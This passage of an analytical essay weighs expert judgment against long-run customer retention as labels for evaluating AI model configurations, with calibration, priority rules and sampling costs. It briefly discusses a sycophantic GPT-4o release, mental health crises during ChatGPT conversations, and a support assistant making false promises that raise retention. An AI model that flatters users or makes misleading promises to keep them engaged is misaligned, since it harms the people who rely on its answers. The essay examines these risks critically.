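average *Y*\* − average *f*(*S*) = average [*Y*\* − *Y*] + average [*Y* − *f*(*S*)]

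An audit can measure the last term, which is the mean residual, but not the term before it, because nobody observes *Y*\*. The support company could pass an audit and ship B after calibrating its judge's scores to experts' verdicts for each configuration, or pass one and ship A after calibrating them to 60-day retention. Both audits would be correct, but they wouldn't help the company choose between experts and retention.

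Landesberg and Narayan call the choice of label a governance question outside their statistics and say it requires knowledge of the field and checks of construct validity. A ranking can be correct even if their equation does not hold, because a constant bias in the experts' verdicts would cancel in the comparison. The definition of *Y*\* also assumes that deliberation would end in a single verdict, but GPT-4o's critics and admirers might deliberate carefully and still disagree.

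### Long-run behaviour or considered judgment

People who treat long-run behaviour as the best evidence of value can argue that customers find out whether the advice worked, whereas an expert reviewer usually sees only the conversation. Behaviour also covers customers who never rate or complain, and continuing to pay costs them money, unlike giving a thumbs-up. Waiting can reveal a benefit that doesn't show in early figures, as it did when YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Relying on behaviour also keeps reviewers from imposing their own taste, since an expert may dislike a chatty assistant that customers sensibly prefer.

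Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment." But their subject is long-term business outcomes, and it would take a further argument to show that these reflect what is good for users.

People who favor considered judgment can reply that people return to things that harm them. In the autumn of 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because troubled people may have used ChatGPT more, but heavy use is still a poor sign that someone is doing well.

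Averages can also fail to show rare disasters. The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so that many cases would not visibly change its retention rate. Reviewers can decide in advance that such conversations are unacceptable and object before a launch, whereas retention figures are available only after users have been harmed.

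Expert review and long-run outcomes are each more convincing on some questions than on others. Experts should prevail on whether a promise matches the refund policy, because a customer who hasn't discovered the error can't react to it. For friendliness or length, what customers do over several months is probably better evidence than an expert's taste. Customers' dependence on the assistant is harder to judge. The company could ask customers after six months whether they are glad they used the assistant as they did, which combines a long horizon with reflection. But someone deeply attached to a chatbot may sincerely say yes, which leaves open whose judgment should count.

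### Rules for using several labels

The company has to ship something before anyone settles these questions. It can keep several labels and write down their priorities before it sees the results. Strict priority for expert acceptance would let a trivial lead there outweigh a large loss of customers, so the company might let retention decide whenever acceptance rates are within 3 points. That rule has a trap:

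| Configuration | Expert acceptance | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 44% |
| Q | 62% | 42% |
| R | 64% | 40% |

P beats Q on retention, Q beats R on retention, and R beats P on acceptance, so comparing them in pairs never produces a winner. The company can avoid this by first dropping every configuration more than 3 points below the best on acceptance, then choosing the one with the highest retention from the rest. In this case, it would drop P and ship Q.

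Some failures should block a launch whatever the averages are. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues distinguished criteria that an output may sometimes fail from those it "must absolutely pass". OpenAI has promised to block launches based on qualitative signals of hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems. Such limits are expensive to verify by random sampling. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous instruction, the company's experts would need to read about 3,000 conversations and find none, at a cost of $30,000. A targeted search costs less, but finding no failures doesn't prove that the configuration is safe.

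The labels need a scheduled review, perhaps every quarter and after any major change to the assistant. Experts can regrade a fixed set of old conversations under the current criteria. Suppose acceptance has risen from 56% to 62% since last year. If last year's conversations also get 62% when regraded, the standard has become more lenient and the assistant probably hasn't improved. The company should keep the old grades and date each version of the criteria so that it can distinguish a more lenient standard from a better assistant.

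The company also needs a rule for when to stop refining the label. It can stop when no plausible remaining error would change the decision, or when another label would cost more than it could be worth. It should not stop because a new label favours the configuration it wanted. If A and B are equally good and the company tries five unrelated labels, the chance that at least one favours A is 97%. A label adopted after the results are known should therefore apply only from the next comparison.

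The choice of labels and their priorities depends partly on the interests of whoever makes it. At OpenAI, the product team followed return visits while the Model Behavior team judged the tone, so the launch depended on whose evidence the company put first. OpenAI has since let users choose among personalities, and in April 2025 it was exploring ways to take democratic feedback on the defaults. Personal settings can resolve differences of taste, but they do little for a user who can't recognise a harmful answer, or for other people the answer affects. At the support company, false promises may raise retention while harming customers, so a manager whose bonus depends on retention should not be the only person deciding how much expert review counts.
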